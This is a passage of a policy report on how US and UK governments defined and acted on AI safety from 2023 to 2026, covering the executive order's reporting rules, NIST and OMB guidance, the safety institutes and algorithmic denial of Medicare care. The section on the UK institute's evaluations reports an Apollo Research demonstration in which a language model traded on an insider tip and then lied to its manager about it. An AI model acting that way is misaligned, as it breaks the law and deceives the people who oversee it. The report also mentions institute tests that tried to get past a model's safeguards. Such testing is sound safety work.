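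The threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower. The drafters did not explain the difference, but a specialised model can be useful for designing organisms or toxins with much less computing than a general chatbot needs. A computing threshold is easy to check and applies before training begins, but it is a crude measure. It takes no account of what the model learns, so a model just below the line could be as dangerous as one just above it.

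### A developer that uses 2 × 10^26 operations

Suppose a US company set out in early 2024 to train a general language model with 2 × 10^26 operations, twice the threshold. On a cluster that only just met the reporting standard, training would take at least two million seconds (2 × 10^26 operations divided by 10^20 per second), or about 23 days. It would take longer in practice because real clusters run below their theoretical maximum. The company would have had to report both the cluster and the model.

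The deadline in the order was for the Commerce Secretary, who had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require companies to report. The department met it with two days to spare. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that usually deals with export controls, sent a mandatory survey on 26 January to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2024). The company in this example would have had to give the government:

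- its current and planned training work, and how it protected that work from attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of its red-team tests, and what it had done to make the model safer
- the existence, location and total computing power of its large clusters

The order directed NIST to write guidance on red-team tests. Until that guidance existed, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help people make biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. The order did not require companies to run these tests, so a company that had not run one would have had no result to report.

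In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. Each notice had to cover the next six months, so a company that decided in early July to start the run in October would have had to email the bureau by 15 July. The bureau would then have sent questions, giving the company 30 days to answer and 14 days to correct an incomplete answer. After its last large run, the company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing new to report.

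Training consists largely of steps that multiply two numbers and add a third, and the bureau also proposed to count each step as two operations. A company that used 6 × 10^25 of these steps would have reached 1.2 × 10^26 operations and had to report, though counting each step as one operation would have put it below the threshold.

However, section 4.2 did not require the company to get a licence, and it gave the Commerce Department no power to delay or block a release. A company could have reported that its model gave real help with bioweapons and then put the model on sale. The public would probably not have found out, because the bureau treated the reports as confidential.

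The duty was the strictest rule in the order, but it also applied to almost no companies for most of 2024. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, all of them technology companies with large resources, and that the threshold for models was above "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies. The drafters had aimed the rule at the next generation of models, which is a reasonable way to prepare for a danger that has not yet arrived.

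### An insurer that uses an algorithm to deny claims

A private health insurer might use a program to decide which treatments to stop paying for, and the program might wrongly cut off an older man like the one in Harris's speech. The order assigned this problem to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and required nothing of the insurer.

| Who had the duty | What they had to do | Deadline |
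|---|---|---|
| The insurer | Nothing | None |
| Health Secretary | Set up an AI task force | 28 January 2024 |
| The task force | Write a strategic plan on responsible use of AI, including in healthcare financing and the administration of benefits | A year after it was set up, so 27 January 2025 at the latest |
| Health Secretary | Have HHS staff develop a strategy for judging the quality of AI tools in healthcare | 27 April 2024 |
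| Health Secretary | Consider ways to help healthcare providers that receive federal money understand and obey anti-discrimination law, such as advice to providers and insurers | 27 April 2024 |
| Health Secretary | Publish a plan on automated systems that states and localities use to run public benefits | 27 April 2024 |
| Health Secretary | Set up a programme with voluntary patient safety organisations to track clinical errors caused by AI | 29 October 2024 |

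The plan on public benefits came closest to what the older man needed. The drafters suggested that it should promote telling people when an automated system was in use, checking regularly for unjust denials, and allowing appeals to a human reviewer. But it concerned programmes that states and localities ran for HHS, so it would have helped him only if his health plan was one of them, and even then the order required the department only to publish a plan.

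The task force could include "regulatory action" in its strategic plan, but only "as appropriate". The latest possible deadline for the plan was a week after Biden left office. The programme on clinical errors would probably have missed the man's case too, since an insurer's refusal to pay is not obviously a clinical error.

The man could not have sued to enforce any of this. Section 13(c) contained the usual statement that the order created no right enforceable against the government, its officials or any other person. The same clause would have prevented a citizen worried about bioweapons from suing to enforce the developer's reporting requirements. The insurer still had to obey existing insurance and anti-discrimination law, and HHS had separate rules on coverage decisions under other statutes.

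### Why the duties differed

The civil rights instructions were weaker in wording as well as in effect. Under section 4.2, the Commerce Secretary "shall require" companies to report. But under section 7, the Attorney General "shall" coordinate with other agencies, call a meeting of civil rights offices within 90 days, and report to the president within a year on the use of AI in sentencing, parole, police surveillance and other parts of criminal justice. The Labor Secretary had a year to publish guidance on hiring discrimination for federal contractors, and the housing department had 180 days to issue guidance on tenant-screening software. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Housing Finance Agency were only "encouraged to consider" requiring the companies they regulate to check for bias, partly because the order's definition of an agency excluded independent regulators,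 which presidents traditionally do not command.

One might conclude that the Biden administration cared more about catastrophic risk. But the law available to it explains much of the difference, since an order can bind private companies only through an existing statute. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to obtain information, by regulation, subpoena or otherwise, in order to study whether US industry can support the national defence. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in the Federal Register that the reports fell under this power:

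1. Makers of military equipment, surveillance devices and cybersecurity software already use AI, and dual-use foundation models could improve their products.
2. The government therefore needs to know who is building these models and whether defence manufacturers will be able to use them.
3. Defence manufacturers cannot rely on models that behave unpredictably or that an enemy can manipulate, so the government also needs test results and details of cybersecurity.
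4. Foreign adversaries and other hostile groups might use the models to develop weapons, so the government needs to know which dangerous abilities the developers have found.

The last step covers what safety researchers cared about most, but it is the furthest from the act's original concern with industrial supply. The act's definition of national defence, which includes homeland security, gives it some support. The argument would not have worked for discrimination, because software that unfairly rejects tenants has no obvious connection with military production.

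Civil rights officials could also rely on existing law. The Fair Housing Act and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act already covered landlords and lenders, whether or not they used AI. The housing department could issue guidance on how the law applied to tenant-screening software, and officials could then enforce that law. No comparable federal law applied to developers of dangerous models, so the government had to create a new duty if it wanted to know anything about those models.

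Most of the instructions in section 4 also placed no requirements on anyone outside government. The Homeland Security Secretary had 180 days to assess whether AI could help people make weapons of mass destruction, and the Energy Secretary had 270 days to develop tools for testing this. Commerce had to report on models with public weights. The main exceptions, besides the reports required from companies, concerned cloud computing and research funding. The order used emergency economic powers for a plan to make US cloud companies tell the government when foreigners trained large models on their machines. Agencies that fund the life sciences were to require researchers to buy synthetic genetic material only from suppliers that screened orders for dangerous sequences.

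### The budget office's memo on the government's own AI

The government could give binding orders to its own agencies without a new law. In section 10.1, Biden told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management, to set minimum practices for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety. OMB published a draft on 1 November 2023, the day of Harris's speech. It received more than 200 written submissions from the public by the 5 December deadline, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

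The final memo, M-24-10, is OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). OMB's director, Shalanda Young, sent it to agency heads on 28 March 2024, the order's deadline. Each agency had to appoint a chief AI officer, publish an inventory of its uses of AI and take proper care when buying AI tools. Agencies also had to work out which of their uses were "safety-impacting", "rights-impacting" or both, and follow minimum practices for them. In *OMB Issues Guidance to Federal Agencies on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law firm Mintz judged this the most significant requirement.

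For example, software that controls a dam raises questions of safety, while software that screens benefit claims raises questions of rights. Biden's order had told OMB to draw on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and NIST's framework for the practices, and to include these where appropriate:

- consulting the public
- checking the quality of the data
- assessing and reducing discriminatory effects
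- telling people that the agency uses AI
- monitoring the system after deployment
- giving people a human review and a remedy when a decision goes against them

In 2022 the White House said the Blueprint was not policy, but less than two years later it was using the document as a source of requirements for agencies.

If a federal benefits agency had used the insurer's algorithm from the earlier example, the memo would almost certainly have treated it as rights-impacting, and the older man could have expected some of the protections on the list. M-24-10 thus gave people dealing with the federal government protections that the order did not give customers of private companies. The memo could also influence software companies indirectly, since Biden had told OMB to ensure that contracts for AI systems followed the guidance.

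According to AHIMA's *Office of Management and Budget Memorandum* (2024), a summary from an association of health information managers, the memo applied to executive branch agencies in general, though some requirements applied only to certain ones. Biden had excluded AI in national security systems, which he left to a separate memorandum. "Safety" also had a narrower meaning in M-24-10 than in section 4 of the order. OMB was concerned with what happens when an agency uses a system, while section 4 covered what criminals, foreign states or the model itself might do with dangerous abilities. An agency could therefore follow every practice in the memo without learning whether the model it had bought could help someone make a pathogen.

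### NIST's list of twelve risks

Biden also told NIST to write a companion to its risk management framework for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, came out on 26 July 2024, the order's 270-day deadline. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse.

| Risk | What it covers |
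|---|---|
| Weapons information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge or designs for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons |
| Confabulation | False content that the system presents with confidence |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Incitement, threats, and encouragement of self-harm or crime |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal information |
| Environmental impacts | Damage from the heavy use of computing |
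| Harmful bias or homogenization | Discrimination, worse performance for some groups or languages, and outputs that are too much alike |
| Human-AI configuration | People relying too much on a system, becoming attached to it or wrongly distrusting it |
| Information integrity | Content that blurs fact and fiction, including disinformation campaigns |
| Information security | Easier cyberattacks, and attacks on the AI system itself |
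| Intellectual property | Copying of protected work or exposure of trade secrets |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Synthetic child abuse material and intimate images of adults without their consent |
| Value chain and component integration | Parts from other suppliers that users cannot trace or check |

The list is in alphabetical order, so weapons come first, under "CBRN" (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), and bias comes sixth. NIST did not rank the risks by importance. It told organisations that they might divide their resources according to how severe and how likely each harm was. This left each company and agency that used the document to decide how much effort each kind of risk should get, a question Harris had also avoided.

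Three of Harris's four examples have close counterparts in the list. Deepfake abuse and disinformation each have an entry, and the entry on bias covers the kind of unequal performance that can lead to wrongful imprisonment, although the profile was about generative AI and police facial recognition usually is not. NIST's staff also suggested grouping the risks, with bias among a model's technical failures and weapons information among its misuses by people. This distinction was more useful than Harris's because malfunctions and deliberate attacks usually need different remedies.

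The staff noted that it can be hard to choose a baseline for measuring harm from bias, since two groups may get different results while both are better off than before. They therefore picked examples in which the AI system left somebody worse off than if no AI system had existed. This partly answers the complaint in the Spectator Australia that people discriminated long before AI did, because it excludes cases where the system treated people no worse than the clerk it replaced. But the standard is narrow, since a system that helps everyone, but one group much less than the others, might be unfair without meeting it.

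On weapons, the staff cited recent research in which language models gave little more help with planning biological attacks than a search engine did. They concluded that the best models in those studies did not substantially raise the risk of an attack, and added that an attacker would still need expertise, materials and equipment. They were more worried about specialised tools for biological and chemical design, which might do more than a text model could. Their assessment applied only to the models of the time.

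Loss of human control is not among the twelve risks, although it was one of the order's three tests for a dangerous model. NIST explained that it had kept to risks with existing evidence and had not considered "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. A footnote quotes the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model but omits the part about serious risks, which contains the three tests. It is reasonable to leave speculative dangers out of a practical guide for businesses, but NIST did not apply the rule consistently. It introduced the weapons risk as something that AI "may" enable in the future and admitted that some of the abilities it described were beyond existing tools.

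The profile was voluntary, like the framework it accompanied. It contained more than 200 suggested actions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Most concerned governance, tracing where content came from, testing before release, and reporting incidents, because NIST's public working group had limited itself to those subjects.

### What agencies had finished by January 2025

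The following documents had come out of the instructions on reporting, agency use and generative AI by the time Biden left office.

| Document | Published | Deadline in the order | Whom it bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI developers | 26 January 2024 | 28 January 2024 | The companies that received it |
| M-24-10 | 28 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | Federal agencies |
| AI 600-1 | 26 July 2024 | 26 July 2024 | Nobody |
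| Rule on quarterly reports | 11 September 2024, as a proposal | None for a permanent rule | Nobody until it became final |

Officials had also begun to act on M-24-10. By October 2024, the Small Business Administration had posted its *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-24-10* (2024) on its website. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) noted in January that the State Department had published a separate guide applying the framework to human rights.

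The deadlines in section 7 all fell by 29 October 2024, before the presidential election. Even if agencies met every deadline, they would have produced guidance, reports and plans, which a later administration could withdraw or ignore. A later administration could also end the reporting duty. The Defense Production Act would remain in force whoever was president, but it only permitted the government to ask for information, and the instruction to ask came from Biden's order.

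M-24-10 was binding on agencies, but OMB had issued it and could replace it, which it did in 2025 after Trump revoked the order. The revocation had less effect on AI 600-1, because companies had never been legally required to follow it.

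## How the UK, the Bletchley summit and the first safety institutes defined AI safety

Britain promised to look at both kinds of risk before the United States did. On 26 October 2023, four days before Biden signed his order, Rishi Sunak announced that Britain would set up the world's first AI Safety Institute. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), he said it would test new models by "exploring all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme.

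This was the only time he mentioned bias. The dangers he listed himself were chemical and biological weapons, terrorism, cyberattacks, disinformation, fraud, child sexual abuse and, in the least likely cases, a complete loss of human control. He read out the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction, but added that nobody needed to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued that leaders should act anyway, because the consequences would be so serious and because the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. Many ethics critics would have rejected the second reason, since they thought companies gained from such warnings.

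Sunak wanted the government to test AI models because only their developers were doing so, under commercial pressure to build the best models fastest, and because only governments could properly assess risks to national security. But he would not "rush to regulate", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. That question is fair for future models, but it is a weaker reason to delay rules on software that wrongly flags people for fraud, since investigators can already study such errors. In the same speech, Sunak said AI could make the public sector more productive, for example by helping to pursue benefit fraudsters.

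### A broad definition and a narrow agenda

The summit that Sunak hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November had a much narrower subject than his institute. In the UK government's introduction to the event, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), officials noted that AI safety had no universally agreed definition and suggested "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI". These harms could be deliberate or accidental, could be physical, psychological, economic or of another type, and could affect anyone from one person to the whole world. This definition was about as broad as Harris's but did not include the word "existential".

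Officials then confined the summit to "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best of the day and a few specialised systems that might have dangerous abilities. Within frontier AI, they focused on misuse, such as biological attacks and cyberattacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. They wrote that they did not want to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but that existing international processes and national policies could best address these. They named the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process, among others. For domestic policy, they pointed to the government's 2023 white paper on AI regulation, which relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law at first.

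The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, viewed this choice favourably. Its *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* notes that British officials justified the summit's focus by pointing to the state of other forums, some of which dealt mainly with different aspects of AI governance. Dividing the work this way is sensible if every part gets done. However, Sunak had already put £100 million into a government taskforce on frontier AI, and officials did not explain whether the bodies responsible for bias had comparable money or powers.

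The programme, published on 16 October and also titled *AI Safety Summit* (2023), was slightly broader than the introduction. It gave delegates four roundtables on risk. Three covered misuse, sudden leaps in ability and loss of control, and the fourth covered the integration of frontier AI into society, including bias, election disruption, crime and global inequality. In a UK government statement after the summit, the chair reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in ability "particularly pressing", and had also had "substantive discussion" of wider effects on society.

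### The open letter to Sunak

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it a "missed opportunity" in an open letter to Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, which represents 48 British unions, coordinated the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. Amnesty International, Mozilla and the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, also signed. Cantwell-Corn (2023), who worked on policy at Connected by Data, published long extracts for the group in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech*.

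The signatories complained about both the guest list and the agenda. They wrote that the summit was a "closed door event" that marginalised the people most affected by AI, while the corporations that built frontier systems sought to shape the rules. They also thought it dwelt too much on speculation about remote "existential risks". They listed harms that people already faced:

- dismissal by algorithm
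- unfair profiling for loans
- biometric surveillance
- discredited methods of predictive policing
- pressure on artists and small businesses from a few powerful technology companies

They argued that governments had to tackle these problems to make AI "truly safe", and that doing so would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Like Harris, they wanted "safety" to include present harms. Abby Burke of the Open Rights Group added that British public bodies were already using automated decisions that exposed citizens to error and bias "on a massive scale".

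The complaint about the guest list was partly fair. The government had limited the event to around 100 participants. It had invited some civil society groups, which the signatories acknowledged but called "selective and limited". The government also partnered with four organisations on preliminary events, but attending these did not give unions a say in what ministers agreed at Bletchley. The complaint about the agenda was a disagreement about priorities, and the signatories did not directly answer the government's claim that other forums would deal with bias.

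Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had made a more specific objection in July. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes him as calling "frontier model" a "moving-target term" that kept existing models out of governance. He was criticizing a definition from four AI companies that counted only models more capable than the most advanced existing ones, so no model already on the market could qualify. The British definition also included models that matched the most advanced ones, so only part of his objection applied to it, but it still left out the loan software and policing tools that the letter's signatories had in mind.

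### What the Bletchley Declaration promised

At the summit, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed on a joint text. The text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has one paragraph on present harms and another on the dangers of frontier AI, and describes both as urgent.

In the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on present harms, the signatories acknowledged that AI posed significant risks in housing, employment, health, justice and other parts of daily life. They welcomed the recognition that human rights, fairness, accountability, bias mitigation and privacy needed attention, called these issues "critically important" and affirmed "the necessity and urgency of addressing them". But they only welcomed work on them in existing forums and did not commit to any of their own.

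The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration wrote that the most significant capabilities of frontier AI had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about systems that might amplify disinformation. They called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks better. They did not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

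The signatories resolved to cooperate on "the broad range of risks posed by AI", again through existing forums, and to intensify their cooperation on frontier AI. Their agenda for frontier AI was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies based on those risks. These policies would include more openness from developers, tools for safety testing and more expertise within governments. The signatories also promised to support an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024.

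Governments acted on the frontier paragraph within months. Countries at the summit commissioned a review of the evidence on advanced AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. Separately, 11 countries and leading companies agreed to collaborate on testing new models, according to the UK AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). An interim version of the review came out in May 2024, just before a second summit in Seoul. The review covered bias among other topics, so present harms returned to the Bletchley process as a subject for scientists to summarise.

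The paragraph on fairness led to no comparable programme. But in September 2024 Britain, the United States and the European Union signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI and human rights, which includes a duty to respect equality and the ban on discrimination. This supports the British argument that other forums could address fairness. It doesn't show that the Bletchley Declaration helped, because negotiations on the treaty had started well before the summit.

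### The UK institute's founding paper

The British government turned its frontier AI taskforce into the new institute at the time of the summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented the government's founding paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. The institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Donelan wrote in her foreword that some risks already harmed people, while the existence of others was more contentious. She also wrote of the "existential upsides" of AI, apparently meaning very large benefits, another use of the word besides Harris's.

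Officials repeated the broad definition of safety from the summit's introduction and added social harms to it. They defined AI security separately, as protecting AI systems from attackers, and put both within the institute's scope. They chose four subjects for its early tests:

- abilities that could help malicious people, for example in cybercrime, chemistry, biology or large disinformation campaigns
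- societal impacts, including manipulation, loss of privacy, biased outputs, damage to democracy and systemic discrimination
- the strength of safeguards and the security of model weights
- loss of control, including a system's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

Discrimination was thus part of the institute's formal remit, and officials planned to study it partly after a model's release, using incident reports and usage data. But the institute would examine advanced general-purpose models, and specialised systems only if they had "high potential for harm", the same scope the summit had used. An insurer's algorithm might conceivably have qualified, but officials wrote that the institute would focus on the most advanced AI. It was therefore more likely to study biased advice from a chatbot than wrongful imprisonment caused by a police force's facial recognition software.

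The institute would not certify any system as safe. The government promised to keep its annual funding at the 2024 to 2025 level until the end of the decade, provided the institute still needed the money.

### Biased career advice and simulated insider trading

The UK AI Safety Institute studied bias at first. Its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024) describes demonstrations of misuse, societal harm and autonomous systems that staff and outside partners prepared for the summit.

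The institute's staff began with an earlier study by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that image generators reproduced and amplified stereotypes. They gave the same prompts to newer and more varied models and took the first 12 images from each. The pictures were better, but the bias remained. Some models still produced mainly non-white faces when asked for "a poor white person".

The staff then designed their own test. They invented profiles of teenagers with various interests, hobbies and personalities, and had a language model act as the teenager's friend and recommend a career. They varied the teenager's sex or the parents' jobs, a proxy for social class, to see whether the advice changed. In the published example, the teenager liked French and history. When the parents were affluent, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time and a historian 4%. When they were less affluent,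 it recommended diplomat 13% of the time and historian 74%.

This was a better test than asking a model for its opinions of rich and poor people, because career advice could affect what someone earns. But the institute published figures for only one pair of profiles, and it did not name the model or give the number of trials. The staff also did not test whether a real teenager would follow the advice, and they acknowledged that the next studies needed more realistic users and settings.

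The demonstrations of other risks were equally preliminary. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, built a simulated company in which a language model traded shares. The model had been told that insider trading was illegal, but under pressure to improve results it acted on an insider tip 70% of the time, and often lied to its manager about it afterwards. The institute stressed that this was a single example and did not show how likely such behaviour would be in real use. Its staff also found that language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023, but this measures knowledge and is weak evidence of whether a novice could make a weapon.

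At this stage the UK AI Safety Institute's work covered risks from discrimination to loss of control. In early 2024 it appointed Chris Summerfield, an Oxford neuroscientist, to lead research on societal impacts. The team said it would now pay particular attention to effects on people's psychology and beliefs.

### What happened to societal impacts in the testing

The institute published its first test results in May 2024, from an April exercise on publicly available models. By then it had more than 30 technical researchers. They tested the models' cyber, chemical and biological abilities, their safeguards and their ability to act autonomously. The summary included no tests of bias or other societal impacts.

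Three documents from the UK AI Safety Institute show how this part of its work changed: a list of its current priorities from October 2024, *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* from around the end of that year, and a February 2025 summary on its website.

| Date | Document | Treatment of societal impacts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Founding paper | One of four subjects for tests, including biased outputs and systemic discrimination |
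| February 2024 | Approach to evaluations | A study of bias, with psychological and epistemic effects next |
| May 2024 | First published test results | No tests reported |
| October 2024 | List of priorities | Whether AI can manipulate beliefs, and whether its advice is safe and beneficial |
| Late 2024 | First-year review | "Impacts on society", named last among the subjects of its tests |
| February 2025 | Website summary | Research on society's resilience, but no mention among the tests |

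Societal impacts stayed on most of the lists, but discrimination dropped out of the descriptions after early 2024. By October the examples were manipulation and bad advice. These also harm individuals, so the institute had not simply abandoned that part of the spectrum, but they differ from wrongful arrests and denied benefits.

The published material may understate the work, since the institute released only part of its results and kept details of its methods confidential. It also had a good reason to specialise, because officials had said in the founding paper that it should do research others could not or would not do. Universities can test a public chatbot for bias, but tests for weapons knowledge may need classified expertise, and tests before release need a company's permission. This justifies putting most of the effort into weapons and cyberattacks, but it also means that "all the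 risks" was a misleading description of what the institute would test.

### The US institute inside NIST

The US institute's tasks were equally broad. According to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's summary of the 1 November announcement, it would develop standards for testing models and ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and work on protecting privacy and reducing algorithmic discrimination. The Commerce Department created the institute inside NIST without an act of Congress, as it announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. NIST suited the institute because it already had a risk framework that covered both bias and catastrophe. According to the Commerce Department, a consortium of about 280 members supported the safety work.

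On 21 May 2024, as the Seoul summit began, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo released a strategic vision for the institute. *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024), a summary by ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the United States, describes the institute's work as covering "the spectrum of risks, including those to national security, public safety, and individual rights". This was close to Harris's phrase but clearer, because it replaced "existential" with three interests that governments ordinarily protect. It still did not specify which risks the institute would test for first.

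On 29 August the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* explains that each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute would study the models' abilities and risks, work on ways to reduce the risks, and suggest improvements together with its British counterpart. The announcement mentions "a range of risk areas" without naming any.

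In late 2024 the two institutes ran their first joint tests, examining an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1 before release. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyber, and software and AI development, and also tried to get past Claude's safeguards. Neither test measured discrimination, though NIST's voluntary guidance that year did cover bias, including in its list of twelve risks from generative AI. So in the United States, "full spectrum" fairly described NIST's guidance and the US institute's stated aims, but not the tests that the companies' models went through.

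### The International Network

Raimondo had announced plans in May for a global network of safety institutes, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Its members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. They came from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission.

In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described it as a forum for technical experts to work towards a common understanding of AI safety risks and how to reduce them. Their priorities were research, testing, guidance and inclusion. By "inclusion" they meant sharing information and tools with countries at every level of development, not testing models for discrimination. The statement is mostly about how the members would cooperate and does not specify how much attention each risk should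 get.

Their first joint exercise also avoided the dispute. Experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general academic knowledge, on how often it invented facts when answering from a given text, and on its performance in several languages. They wanted to find out why different laboratories get different results from the same model, a problem that affects tests for both bias and weapons knowledge.

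## Algorithmic denial of healthcare as a test case

The older man in Harris's speech, who lost his healthcare plan to a faulty algorithm, resembled patients journalists had been reporting on since March 2023. They had Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. The government pays a Medicare Advantage insurer a fixed sum per member, so the insurer keeps more money when it pays for less care. By 2023 more than 30 million people had such plans, over half of those eligible, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024).

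The patients in these reports generally remained in their plans but lost coverage for one stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation hospital. Harris's wording was therefore looser than the documented cases, though losing that coverage could be just as serious for a frail person.

### How a predicted length of stay can end a patient's cover

People who have had a stroke or a bad fall often move from hospital to a nursing facility to recover. Medicare Advantage insurers usually require prior authorization for this, meaning that they must approve the care before it starts, and they then decide how long to go on paying. Several of them hired naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, to manage these cases. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long each patient will need care. KFF Health News has described how it does so, and reporters at the medical news site STAT traced what could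 follow:

1. The software compares the patient with similar people in millions of medical records, using age, diagnosis, existing illnesses and other factors.
2. It predicts what kind of care the patient will need, and for how many days.
3. The insurer tells the patient that it will stop paying on or about the predicted date.
4. The patient goes home, pays for the rest of the stay or appeals.

Ross and Herman, the STAT reporters, gave the example of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old woman in Wisconsin with a broken shoulder. The algorithm predicted that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing home, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, when she still could not dress herself or use the toilet without help. A federal judge later ruled that the insurer owed her for over three more weeks of care.

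A prediction of this kind can be accurate on average and still be wrong for many patients. If the software predicts the median stay of similar patients, about half of those patients stayed longer. An insurer that treats the median as an end date will stop paying too early for roughly half its members, even if the software works as intended. The past records may also include stays that insurers cut short, so the predictions would reflect earlier refusals as well as medical need.

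NaviHealth told STAT that it did not use the tool "to make coverage determinations", and that the tool only helped staff inform families and providers about the care a patient might need. STAT's later reporting makes this hard to accept in full. According to a summary by the consumer group Public Citizen, naviHealth pressed employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours, although managers may have applied the target to an average across many patients. Outsiders could not check the predictions because naviHealth had published no study of how the tool performed in real use (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2024).

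### The suit against UnitedHealth

On 14 November 2023, two weeks after Harris spoke, the families of two dead Medicare Advantage members sued UnitedHealth Group and naviHealth in Minnesota. They alleged that the companies had used nH Predict to override doctors and refuse care that the plans covered. They also alleged that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, and called this the tool's error rate.

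Reversal rates cover only the denials that patients appeal, so they don't measure how often insurers wrongly deny care overall. Across Medicare Advantage, patients challenged fewer than 10% of denied requests in 2022, and those who did probably had stronger cases than most. KFF, a health policy research group, suggests that reversal rates may also be high because insurers prefer to give way early, since losing before an independent reviewer can lower a plan's official quality rating. The low appeal rate is also a reason to criticize insurers, because wrongful denials stand when nobody challenges them.

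The courts have so far decided only which claims may continue. On 13 February 2025, the judge allowed part of the suit to proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. He held that federal Medicare law displaced several of the state-law claims but kept those for breach of contract, according to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025). The plaintiffs must therefore show that UnitedHealth broke the terms of its own plan documents, not only that an algorithm was unfair or inaccurate.

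In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents in six of the seven categories the plaintiffs had requested, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* (Becker's). The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) still describes the defendants' use of nH Predict to deny care as an allegation. In May the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence for treating the suit as a class action.

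The plaintiffs say that members would have paid less for their plans had they known that nH Predict would replace the promised review of claims. On 10 August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which can stop courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed a week later, argues that UnitedHealth had known the plaintiffs' theory since 2023 and had waited too long. By then, almost three years after the suit began, the court had not ruled on whether UnitedHealth wrongly denied anyone care.

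### Denial rates in the Senate report

The Senate subcommittee's October 2024 report has firmer numbers, which its Democratic majority staff based on more than 280,000 pages of documents from the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers. Together, these insurers covered nearly 60% of the program's members. In 2022, all three denied requests for post-acute care (nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay) far more often than other requests.

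| Insurer | Denial rate for post-acute care in 2022, compared with the insurer's overall rate | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | About 3 times as high | From 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022 |
| CVS | About 3 times as high | Rate fairly stable, but 57.5% more requests went through review while membership grew by about 40% |
| Humana | Over 16 times as high | Denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022 |

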